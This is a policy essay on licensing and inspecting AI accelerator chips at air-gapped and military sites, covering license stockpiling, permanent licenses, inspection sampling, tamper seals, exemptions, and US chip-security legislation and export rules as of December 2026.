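Metered licenses can pile up even if nobody plans it. Suppose the cluster receives a full month's licenses on every disc but runs its chips only half the time. After a year it would have saved 180 days of allowance, enough for 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after a refusal. Numbering the licenses doesn't prevent this, because the site can use them in order while running several months behind.

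One possible limit is a cap on the chip's balance. Petrie's 2024 chip already checks that the amount on a license is reasonable, so that it can reject a negative number, for example. The same check could reject any license that would raise the balance above 45 days. But the cap wouldn't apply to license files on a relay server, which staff could load one at a time as the balance fell.

A cap is more effective with random nonces, because they prevent the site from stockpiling usable license files outside the chip. Without the cap, the site could still keep requesting licenses and adding them to the balance on the chip.

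The authority could set activation dates for numbered licenses. A chip might accept its March license only between March 1 and April 15, and its April license only between April 1 and May 15. The closing date prevents stockpiling, since an opening date alone would only stop the site from using licenses early. The site could then hold at most two months' worth of usable licenses not yet loaded into each chip. The authority would still have to include those licenses in the stopping time, and the chips would need trustworthy clocks.

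The authority could also use the attestations that Petrie recommends as proof of use, and replace only the allowance that each chip had spent. If a chip used ten days' worth in a month, it would get ten more, which would bring its total back to 45 days' worth however slowly the cluster worked. This doesn't require a clock or penalize a site for leaving chips idle.

But it again requires the regular outbound message that numbered licenses otherwise avoid, and the authority would learn from that message how heavily every chip had been used.

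*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement in which chips would periodically share signed certificates and lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrived within an expected time. At an air-gapped site, that time would have to cover the full round trip plus a reserve, or a slow review could disable the cluster. The paper also suggests that chips could keep a secure count of their certificates. An inspector could presumably read this count on site, avoiding the monthly export.

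Activation dates look better for the classified cluster if its chips have reliable clocks, because nothing has to leave the building. If the chips don't have reliable clocks, the authority should ask for proof of use. Without either activation dates or proof of use, the authority would have to assume that the site still had every license it couldn't show it had used, so the stopping time could grow with every delivery.

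### Permanent licenses

Cisco already sells licenses with no end date to customers whose networks can't contact it. Cisco's *Zero-Fail Connectivity for Air-Gapped Networks*, updated in May 2026, describes two options for defense and critical-infrastructure sites. One activates selected features, typically for three years. The other activates every function for the life of the hardware, with no renewals.

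Setting up a permanent license on an air-gapped firewall takes a single exchange of codes with Cisco's website. Cisco says the license then permits "perpetual, unlimited use".

Cisco checks customers before issuing the license. Under its *Prerequisites for Universal Permanent License Reservation*, they must get their account representative's approval and buy enough standard licenses and subscriptions for all their devices. Customers who need export-controlled strong encryption must also be eligible for it.

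After that, Cisco has little control. A customer can return a permanent license by generating a release code on the firewall and entering it on Cisco's website, but only the customer can start this process. Cisco advertises this independence, saying that it "cannot remotely access or influence deployed systems".

This is good evidence that a permanent license removes the work of renewal. Other upkeep remains, and Cisco's *How to Implement Universal Permanent Licensing* tells customers to schedule their own reminders for it. But Cisco loses little by giving up control, because its customers have already paid. A licensing authority would lose the power that operating licenses are supposed to provide, because it could no longer stop the chips by refusing to renew. Over an assumed five-year life, the 10,000 chips could perform about 6.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the authority got a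 court order or sent someone to disconnect them.

Cisco argues that critical networks need permanent licenses because they must keep running without outside interference. Part of this concern is that a renewal might arrive late. A larger reserve can address this, as the table shows for the classified cluster.

| Arrangement | Longest delay it covers | Stopping time | Operations after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
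| Monthly delivery, 15-day reserve | 15 days | 50 days | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Delivery every 90 days, 30-day reserve | 30 days | 125 days | 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Monthly delivery, 90-day reserve | 90 days | 125 days | 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Permanent license | Any | Life of the chips | 63 × 10<sup>25</sup> over five years |

The two middle arrangements have the same stopping time, but the one with monthly deliveries covers a delay three times as long. It needs eight more deliveries a year, which would cost about $53,000 in staff time at the earlier estimate of $6,600 each. An idle day at the cluster costs $480,000. Operators of critical sites who want more protection should therefore ask for a larger reserve before they ask for less frequent deliveries.

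A 90-day reserve wouldn't be enough if the authority stopped working. In Petrie's worst case, an attacker destroys every copy of the signing key, and the chips eventually stop working however much allowance they held. This is the best practical argument for a permanent license, but the authority could instead sign a year of emergency licenses in advance and leave them with a trusted office away from the site. The office would release them only if the authority could no longer sign. These licenses wouldn't add to the normal stopping time as long as the site had no access to them. If the site's commander could get to them, the authority would have to add the whole year to that time.

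The other concern is that an outside licensing authority might deliberately refuse to renew a license. No reserve can remove that possibility, because the license only serves its purpose if the authority can refuse. A defense ministry that won't accept any end date is therefore asking for an exemption from licensing.

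## Inspecting sites that cannot report remotely

A site with numbered licenses and a 90-day reserve may send its issuing authority only paper receipts for months. Even a new license request shows only that somebody has a list of device IDs. The custodian could copy out the same list every month after the owner had sold a hundred of the chips. Petrie therefore expects regulators to inspect sites at random and stop licensing any chips they find missing. Petrie doesn't describe the inspections, so the procedure below is a suggestion that draws on studies of how governments might verify AI agreements and on older arms treaties.

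At the classified cluster, an inspection could establish that:

- the chips on the list are in the building
- the seals on them are unbroken
- they run approved firmware
- the unused licenses on site match the authority's records
- the delegated issuer, if the site has one, has kept to its quota.

Inspectors can't tell from a meter reading what the chips have computed since the last visit, because training a new model and answering questions with an old one can produce the same reading.

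To find out more, inspectors would need trustworthy logs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed firmware that interrupts a chip at random moments, copies the model weights in its memory, and records a hash of them. At an air-gapped site, the hash would stay on the chip until an inspector came to read it. The owner would then have to produce a training record that leads to those weights, and both sides would test the record on a small cluster that both trusted. Shavit says the known tests are not yet provably secure, and in 2026 Ansari still rated the approach as needing R&D.

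If such logs existed, inspectors would need to read only a small share of them, because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. For an owner of 10,000 chips that each saved a hash every ten days on average, Shavit's formula gives about 76 checks a year. Those checks would have a 90% chance of catching a run that reached twice a limit of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

A visit also can't reveal undeclared chips in another building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence to find them, none of which requires new technology. Inspectors could hold some of the interviews during the visit.

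### The visit in order

1. **Inventory.** The site gives the inspectors a current list of its chips and stops moving hardware in or out. The list includes spares and broken chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would count a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.
2. **Random selection.** The inspectors name a random sample of device IDs, as Baker recommends in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). If the site doubts that the choice is random, each side can write down a secret number and use the sum to start the draw.
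3. **Physical check.** Staff lead the inspectors to each selected chip within minutes. The inspectors read its serial number and compare its seal with a photograph from the previous visit.
4. **Local attestation.** A portable computer, the offline verifier, asks the chips for signed statements and checks them on the spot.
5. **Log reconciliation.** The inspectors compare the chips' license records with the site's stock and the authority's signing log.
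6. **Cleared report.** A security reviewer approves a short list of findings before it leaves the building.

An online verifier might look up a chip's public key or the latest list of unsafe firmware. An offline verifier has to carry stored copies of both, so it could approve firmware with a flaw discovered after its list was last updated. The verifier sends each chip a fresh nonce, and the chip signs a reply giving its firmware version, the oldest firmware version it will accept, the last license number it used, and its remaining allowance.

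The verifier can send a challenge to every chip in the cluster, not just a sample. At one second per chip, 10,000 replies would take less than three hours. A missing chip would fail this check unless someone had copied its secret key or connected it through a hidden cable. Physically inspecting a sample guards against both by confirming that the chips giving the replies are in the racks.

The site might suspect the verification device of recording secrets, and the inspectors might suspect the site's staff of altering the device. The inspectors could bring two identical devices and let the site choose one to use and one to take apart. Afterward, the site would keep or destroy the storage from both.

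Inspectors check that every license issued is accounted for. Suppose the authority has sent twelve 30-day licenses to each of 10,000 chips, or 120,000 in total. The chips' records account for 108,000, the relay holds 9,500, and signed forms show that staff destroyed 1,500. That leaves 1,000 missing. If 800 of these have lower numbers than the last license their chip used, they no longer work. The other 200 could still provide 6,000 chip-days of computing, so the authority should include them when it calculates the stopping time. For a delegated issuer, inspectors would also compare its log with its quota and with the hashes on earlier receipts.

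The final report could fit on one page. It might list how many chips were selected, how many failed each check, and how many usable licenses were missing, but leave out the rack layout and any description of the work. If the reviewer blocks a finding, the report should at least record that the inspectors had one.

### How many chips to check

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips are missing and the inspectors check 294. Each missing chip has a 97.06% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.9706<sup>100</sup>, or 5%. The inspectors therefore have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only ten chips are missing, they need about 2,590 checks for the same chance.

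The table assumes that three pairs of inspectors work eight hours a day and spend five minutes on each chip. It uses the earlier estimate of computing speed and assumes that the missing chips still have valid licenses.

| Missing chips | Checks for a 95% chance | Working days | Operations the missing chips could perform in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | Less than 1 | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
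| 100 | 294 | 1 | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 17 | 1,615 | 6 | 2.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 10 | 2,588 | 9 | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 1 | 9,500 | 33 | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The authority must decide how large a loss it wants to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", such as eight kilograms of plutonium. The draft AI treaty would ban clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites, which is why the table has a row for 17. Checking for a loss that small takes more than a week. An authority worried only about a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation training run could finish in a morning, but it might overlook an owner who took a few chips from each of many sites.

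These figures depend on the inspectors choosing individual chips at random. Choosing three racks out of 100 and checking all 300 chips in them would be quicker, but if the 100 missing chips all came from one rack, the inspectors would have only a 3% chance of choosing it. Letting staff suggest a "representative" sample would be even less reliable.

The calculation also assumes that every check is accurate and that nobody swaps chips during the visit. If a fake chip passed one time in five, the inspectors would need about 370 checks instead of 294. Unique IDs prevent staff from passing off a borrowed chip as a missing one, but staff could still bring the missing chip back from another building. Short notice makes this harder, as does a short time between naming a chip and seeing it. The draft treaty would let officials search people and vehicles leaving a suspected site before an inspection.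 To stop staff from bringing chips back, officials would also have to search those arriving.

Honest sites will sometimes fail inspections. If clerks have recorded ten chips incorrectly, a sample of 294 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. The authority should therefore give the site a few days to explain before refusing any licenses.

### Seals and laboratory tests

Inspectors cannot trust a chip just because it is present, since its owner may have disabled the license check. Shavit argues that most attacks of this kind cause damage that is very hard to hide from an inspector, especially if the packaging shows when it has been opened. Ansari similarly argues that tamper evidence is the right standard. A state's laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing this to thousands, one by one, would be too expensive. For inspections to work, such an attack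 only has to be likely to leave evidence.

Inspectors can easily see a broken seal but may miss a careful alteration inside the chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements, recommends X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward. These tests are difficult to carry out on a large scale because, as *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains, they require specialist equipment, skilled analysts and a lot of time per chip. Laboratories therefore usually test small samples or parts they already suspect. The most conclusive tests usually destroy the chip.

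Destructive testing is a poor way to find a few altered chips. *TPAD* (2015), a study of malicious circuits, estimated that finding five altered chips in a batch of 10,000 with 99% probability would require destroying close to 60% of the batch. A site might agree to give up ten chips, worth about $310,000 at the draft treaty's 2025 prices. Testing those ten would have a 95% chance of revealing an alteration only if at least a quarter of the cluster's chips had been altered.

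Most of the inspection would be better done at the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes sending security chips to randomly assigned testing facilities and examining a small sample in enough detail to compare it with the intended design. Seals could then protect the approved chips on their way to the site, and a visiting inspector would mainly check the seals.

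Inspectors should also avoid turning chips off. If each server holds eight chips, 294 randomly selected chips would be spread across about 260 servers, which hold about 2,100 chips in total. Shutting these servers down for an hour would cost about $4,200 in computing time, and with numbered licenses the chips could restart using their spare licenses. With random nonces, the chips would have to wait five days for new licenses, at a loss of roughly $500,000.

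Shavit's alternative is to remove sensitive parts such as storage, then take the selected chips to a neutral site. A company with an isolated cluster might prefer this to having inspectors in its building. A classified site probably wouldn't, since it would have to prove that nothing secret remained on any chip it released.

### Entering a secret building

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request an inspection of any facility in another member's territory, including one containing unrelated military secrets. To make this acceptable, Part X of the convention's Verification Annex lets the host country manage the inspectors' access. The host may remove papers, cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and have the inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to some areas. In return, it must make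 every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

Much of this would work at the classified cluster. Staff could cover screens, cables and labels, leaving only serial numbers and seals visible. The chips have to be running to respond to the verifier, so staff couldn't shut everything down, but they could clear secret data from each server before it is checked. But the rules for these surprise visits have had little practical testing, because no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

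The IAEA has much more experience. Its Model Additional Protocol also allows managed access, as long as inspectors can still get credible assurance that a site has no undeclared nuclear material. Between visits, the agency relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to the draft AI treaty. The operator of a classified site would probably refuse a camera among the racks, but might accept one facing the only door through which chips can leave. Ansari points out that nuclear material, unlike chips, gives off radiation that border guards can detect.

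Under a third arrangement, inspectors stay outside the site and check what leaves. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let American and Soviet inspectors do this at each other's former missile factories, where they could check any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. A chip fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data center would have to search the bags of everyone leaving.

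Who carries out the inspection matters as much as what they can see.

| Team | Risk to secrets | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared domestic inspectors | Low, since they can already hold the necessary clearances | Good enough for a national regulator, but weak abroad if one government controls both the site and the inspectors |
| Foreign inspectors | High, since they may learn the layout, staff and equipment | Strong, if they can see enough |
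| Joint team | Moderate, if only domestic members enter secret areas | Fairly strong, if foreign members choose the sample and check the chips' replies |

Domestic inspection of private sites is already routine in other industries. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. For a classified cluster licensed by its own government, domestic inspectors with security clearances are probably enough.

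A foreign government would want more assurance. The draft treaty would require both the inspected country and the one requesting the inspection to approve the team, and would allow less foreign access at sensitive sites. A joint team could make up for some of that lost access by using the chips' signatures, which a dishonest domestic inspector couldn't forge. The foreign members would wait outside, choose the device IDs, and write a nonce for each. Their domestic colleagues would take the nonces in and bring back the signed replies within an agreed time. The foreign members would still depend on their colleagues to report truthfully on seals.

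At 200 bytes each, 294 replies would total about 59 kilobytes, or roughly 30 pages of mostly unreadable data. If the reviewer refused to release that much, the verifier could check the replies on site and print only the number of passes and failures, but the foreign members would then have to trust the verifier too.

### Readiness and staffing

Recent studies seem to disagree about whether governments could start verification now, mainly because the studies are about verifying different things. Ansari calls physical inspection "currently deployable", and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* claims that inspectors could begin visiting data centers and counting chips immediately if countries let them in. But Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules about data-center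 computation, and would need about five years of serious effort to do so. Inspectors with access can count chips, but finding out what the chips did requires technology that doesn't exist yet.

Local attestation falls between the two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that owners could probably get around chip-based checks until research advances substantially. This weakness is serious if the inspected government wants to cheat, but less so if a government is inspecting its own cluster.

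Shavit guesses that one inspector could fully check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. That allows much more time than the five minutes assumed above, because it includes reading logs and looking for tampering. At this rate, six inspectors would need about 12 working days to check 294 chips. To inspect 100 similar sites every three months, an authority would need about 118 full-time inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 in 2021, so this number is plausible, though the authority might struggle to find people with both chip expertise and the right clearances.

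### Inspections and longer licenses

An inspection can give the authority a reason to stop a site, but it doesn't stop the chips. If inspectors find a violation the day after a delivery, the cluster can keep running on the licenses it already holds for about 45 days with a 15-day reserve, or 120 days with a 90-day reserve.

When licenses are short, inspections are a useful supplement and can be fairly rare. If someone stole 100 chips with 45 days of allowance each and kept them powered, the chips could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations before stopping, which is less than 2% of 10<sup>25</sup>. Inspectors who visit yearly might discover the theft months later, but by then the chips would be useless without new licenses.

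Longer licenses make inspections more important. The authority could offer the 90-day reserve only to sites that accept a visit every three months, which is also how often the draft treaty would have countries update their chip registers. If each visit took six inspectors five days, at the assumed $100 an hour, four visits a year would cost about $96,000 before travel. An idle day costs $480,000, so the larger reserve would cover that cost if it prevented one idle day every five years.

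If the site later canceled a visit, the authority could skip two monthly deliveries and send only 15 days of licenses with the third. This would cut the site's allowance after a delivery from 120 days to 45 without shutting down the chips at any point.

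## Exempting government and military sites

A government may reject both expiring licenses and inspections at its most secret sites and ask instead for an exemption, which frees a site or its chips from some or all licensing duties. An exemption can take at least four forms, and under two of them someone can still stop the chips by refusing a license.

### Four kinds of exemption

The simplest exemption is a chip that never checks for a license. The accelerators now at classified sites presumably all work this way, since no one has published a deployment of operating licenses, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to leave them as they are. The owner can switch off such a chip, and a court can order the owner to do so, but no authority can disable it by withholding a license, so it would also work for anyone who stole it.

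A permanent license satisfies the chip's built-in check indefinitely, so a thief who took both the chip and its license file could still use the chip freely. The advantage is that the authority has to sign a license for each chip, so it knows how many it has released and can refuse to license the next batch.

A government could also issue licenses to itself. The ministry would hold the signing key, and its chips would accept only licenses signed with that key. Unlike a delegated issuer, which works within another party's quota, the ministry would set its own limits. It could still stop issuing licenses for a stolen rack or for chips held by a commander who ignored orders. In Petrie's 2025 design, which builds the public key into the chip's wiring, the manufacturer would have to make a special version of the chip for each such government.

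The smallest exemption keeps ordinary licensing but reduces reporting. An outside authority can still refuse to renew licenses, but it accepts pseudonyms, a fixed number of requests each month, or assurances from a cleared intermediary.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the chips | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| No license check | Only the owner, or someone who can give the owner orders | Almost nothing without visiting |
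| Permanent license | The same, once the authority has signed | How many chips the authority has released, if it shares its log |
| Government licenses itself | That government | Whatever the government chooses to show |
| Ordinary licensing, reduced reporting | The outside authority | Roughly how many licenses the site receives, but little about their use |

A ministry that objects to foreign control could issue its own licenses, and one that worries about secrecy may need only reduced reporting. A ministry has a reason to want one of the first two options only if it thinks its own licensing system might fail or that an enemy might break it.

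### Why a military might refuse

That fear is reasonable in wartime, because an enemy who destroyed the signing key or blocked renewals could eventually shut down a country's military AI without attacking its bases. Large reserves, emergency licenses and backup keys would make this harder, but they wouldn't help if the license check had a fault that nobody noticed until the chips stopped.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for a full exemption. Even a bare request for licenses reveals to the authority that a site exists, which some governments might not accept. But a ministry that signs its own licenses doesn't have to tell anyone outside it, so it can keep the site secret and still be able to stop stolen chips.

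Ansari expected many states to object to foreign or vendor control, and this objection is probably the hardest to resolve through negotiation. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that any backdoors existed. The following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a general objection titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware."

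Reber argued that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw that users could not control and that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. His main precedent was the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in means of access for the authorities, which the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found weaknesses in it. Reber also rejected the comparison with features that find or erase a lost phone, because owners choose to use those.

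Petrie's licensing design answers part of this. A hacker has no "off" command to send and no secret key to steal from the security blocks, and a license gives nobody access to the data on the chip. But an attacker could still interrupt renewals, and Reber's point about permanence also holds, because a software update couldn't fix a serious fault in thousands of circuits on each chip.

Supporters of chip tracking answer differently, saying they aren't asking for a kill switch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), written three weeks before Reber's post, said that the bill shouldn't be read as directing the government to require one. That protects the bill from Reber's objection but doesn't defend operating licenses.

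NVIDIA's argument doesn't really support a military exemption either, because if a kill switch is too dangerous for an army, it may also be too dangerous for a hospital or an electricity grid. A government that exempted its own forces on these grounds would have to explain why civilian users should bear the risk.

### What could go wrong with an exemption

An exempt chip would be worth more to a smuggler than a licensed one, because it would never need renewal. Smugglers already operate on a large scale. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. The office of Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). At the draft treaty's price of about $31,000 per chip,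 $100 million would buy about 3,200. Rounds's office adds that some restricted chips reached Chinese military research institutions. Rounds is promoting a bill against smuggling, and his office's figures concern commercial chips rather than thefts from military bases, but they suggest that well-funded buyers would look for exempt chips.

False claims are harder to detect than theft. Governments increasingly buy computing from companies, and a company that serves a ministry and the public from neighboring buildings could describe both clusters as military. A government might encourage this to help a national AI company escape an international limit. Inspectors who found 10,000 chips in a building marked as a defense site would have trouble disproving the claim, because training a military model and training a commercial one can look the same from outside.

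An exemption could also defeat the purpose of an agreement without anyone cheating. If two rival governments fear each other's secret AI projects, a treaty that licenses only their companies' chips leaves out the computing they fear most. Each government might then move more of its AI development to exempt sites, partly because it expects the other to do the same.

### The law in December 2026

In early December 2026, no US law required AI chips to check an operating license, so American military sites needed no exemption. Congress was considering a bill on where exported chips go, and the Commerce Department had just tightened its rules on who may receive them.

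Supporters of the bill, the Chip Security Act, wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed had just agreed, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, and its final text wasn't public. The sources described the changes to the act as minimal, so the best guide to its contents is a June version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, by its House sponsor, Huizenga (2026).

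Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. It could be a periodic audit, a statement by a reliable company that every chip is accounted for, or a location check.

The text has no separate exemption for government or military sites. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the rules to chips in the United States, which leaves out the classified cluster if it is on American soil. A US military cluster at a base in Germany or Japan might be covered. Because the text allows requirements to vary by region and by party, Commerce could let such a site use audits or signed statements, both of which work behind an air gap. Commerce could also waive the rules, on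 grounds that include national security and competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

Like the 2025 draft, the text does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than a ban, since Commerce could still require one under another law. The act also orders yearly studies of stronger mechanisms, which Commerce could later require for exports. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, calculates from a similar version of the act that this could take about four years, in a blog post titled *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. If the act became law in December 2026, stronger requirements might not arrive until late 2030.

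Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, has proposed something much closer to an operating license. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop them from booting if they lacked proper permission under export controls. The boot restriction would have tied the operating license directly to the export license. Foster then cosponsored the Chip Security Act, which included the tracking but not the boot restriction. The 2025 draft mentions a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, apparently as wording to delete, and Huizenga's text omits it.

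Foster has since said that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could carry out the act's measures (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA's trade association had called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. Even if he is right, the conversation was about tracking, so it isn't evidence that NVIDIA could or would prevent chips from booting.

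The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires an export license for chips going to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires a license for shipments to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore. US-headquartered companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

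Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the data-center threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. A foreign data center needs new permission if it starts using them to supply restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But this duty falls on the owner, and the chips would keep running even if the data center illegally ignored it.

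| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Reportedly cleared for the defense bill, but not law | Proof that exported chips haven't gone to a forbidden country |
| November 2026 export rule | In force | Permission to ship chips, or to use them for certain foreign customers |
| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Announced days earlier as company policy | Location tracking for some cloud customers outside the US |
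| Foster's boot proposal | Not in the Chip Security Act | Whether the chip can operate |

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have had a rule for military exemptions since the early 1970s, in paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for the IAEA's agreements with countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. These countries may still use nuclear material for some military purposes. For example, a country may put uranium in a submarine's reactor and ask the IAEA to suspend its checks, known as safeguards, while the uranium is in the reactor.

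The country must first tell the agency what it plans and confirm that the use doesn't break any promise to keep that material for peaceful purposes, and that it won't make the material into a nuclear explosive. The two sides then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards won't apply. The country keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

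The agency has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. It can't demand classified knowledge of the military activity or approve the activity itself. So while the exemption lasts, the agency can't check the declared total by its usual methods. Outside estimates put the fuel in an American or British submarine at a few hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity for the uranium-235 in such material is 25 kilograms, and a small part of one submarine's fuel could contain that much.

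No country had completed an arrangement under paragraph 14 by 2025, although Australia and Brazil were discussing submarine plans with the agency. Australia expects to receive its reactors as welded units, which would be very difficult to open without disabling the submarine. This reduces the risk of diversion while normal inspections are suspended. A sealed server rack could similarly make chips harder to divert from an exempt AI site, though staff would have to break the seal for every repair.

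A chip version of paragraph 14 would be easy to write. The ministry would declare that it was taking, say, 10,000 accelerators out of licensing, state for how long, and pledge not to use them for a prohibited training run. The authority would know the number and type of chips but not what they were running.

But this exemption would leave a larger gap than the nuclear rule does. If someone diverts uranium from a submarine's fuel to make a bomb, inspectors might discover the shortage when the fuel comes back. A chip can be used for a prohibited training run and returned intact, so counting the chips afterward would rule out theft but not misuse.

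The model agreement also applies only to countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require safeguards on the military programs of the five nuclear powers it recognizes. An AI agreement that followed this example would leave out the governments with the largest military AI programs.

### The European precedent

The European Union's AI Act has a much broader exclusion. Under Article 2(3), the act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. The article also leaves national security to the member states.

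A developer that relies on this exclusion doesn't have to notify a regulator under the act, state how many systems it has, or accept an end date. The developer initially decides whether its own system qualifies. A regulator could challenge that decision, but only after learning about the system, which secrecy makes less likely. The act therefore provides no check on military systems or on how many systems developers claim are military. National law may still impose controls, but these can differ between countries.

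The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. The act's introductory text says that a military system becomes subject to the act if someone also uses it for civilian, humanitarian or law-enforcement purposes, even temporarily. A company that sells one system to both a ministry and the public can't use the exclusion to avoid its duties.

A licensing law could copy this test and withdraw the exemption from any cluster that did civilian work. The test would be harder to apply to chips than to AI systems. An AI system for choosing missile targets has a fairly clear purpose, but the accelerator that runs it can train a commercial chatbot the same day. The owner would need to keep records of every job, and someone with the right clearance would have to read them.

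### What a 5% exemption would release

If a licensing agreement covers 10 million AI chips and governments agree to exempt 5% for military use, 500,000 chips would be exempt, enough for 50 clusters the size of the classified one. The table shows how many training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations these chips could complete at the computing speed assumed earlier if they did nothing else.

| Share exempt | Chips | Clusters of 10,000 | Possible training runs a year |
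|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 50 | About 630 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 | About 126 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 | About 13 |

Even the smallest exemption in the table leaves room for about one enormous run a month in a single cluster, although real military sites would spend much of their time on other work and air-gapped clusters in different places couldn't easily combine for such a run.

Small losses would matter too. If thieves took 5,000 of the 500,000 chips, or 1%, they could perform about 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations over five years. If the stolen chips had instead held 45 days of licenses issued by their own government, they would have stopped after about 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a fortieth as many. This is a strong argument for governments to license their own chips instead of buying ones that run without licenses.

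An exemption set as a percentage of the world's AI chips also grows automatically as the stock grows. If the stock doubled to 20 million, a 5% exemption would rise from 500,000 chips to a million. Faster chips would increase the exempt computing power further. Negotiators would do better to limit the exemption to a fixed total processing performance and review that limit every few years.

### Narrower rules

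An agreement could limit an exemption to listed device IDs. The ministry would list the cluster's 10,000 chips and perhaps 200 spares, and any chip it bought later would need a license. This would prevent the ministry from claiming that everything in a building is military. If the list is too secret to share, the ministry could give the other side only a hash of it, calculated with a secret random number so that nobody could test guesses. The hash would commit the ministry to the list as of that date, so it couldn't secretly add chips later. But a list has no effect on chips that don't check for a license. Technical enforcement would therefore require the listed chips to have licenses too, though these could be permanent.

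An expiry date means the ministry has to request the exemption again. If the chips enforce the date, a one-year exemption is a one-year license. If only the law enforces it, the chips will keep running after the date until someone acts. Ministries would probably want an automatic extension in wartime. Requiring a vote in the legislature, or at least notice to the other parties, would make it harder to declare a long "emergency" just to keep the exemption.

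Under a transfer ban, the ministry couldn't sell, lend or export exempt chips. The risk of a violation is greatest when the military replaces its hardware, because 10,000 used accelerators that never need a license would be easy to sell. The ministry could destroy them in front of a witness. Alternatively, the manufacturer could include a one-way fuse that, once blown, permanently turns on the license check. Staff would have to blow it before a chip left the site. Nobody seems to have proposed such a fuse, and it would require a new chip design. Huizenga's text already requires companies that vouch for their chips to show secure control over repair and disposal as well as operation.

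The ban should also cover use by outsiders. The November export rule accounts for customers who can benefit from a chip without possessing it. An air gap prevents remote access to the classified cluster, but a company could send in its training data on a drive and collect the finished model later.

Independent review would help guard against false claims of military status. The reviewer might be an inspector general or a legislative committee, cleared to enter the site but not answerable to the ministry that runs it. It could check who owned the chips, read a sample of the job records, and ask whether a contractor was doing private work. The Chip Security Act's waiver offers a modest model, because the Commerce Department would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification before using it. But a domestic reviewer wouldn't do much to reassure a rival government, and it would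 still depend on job records kept by the site's own staff.

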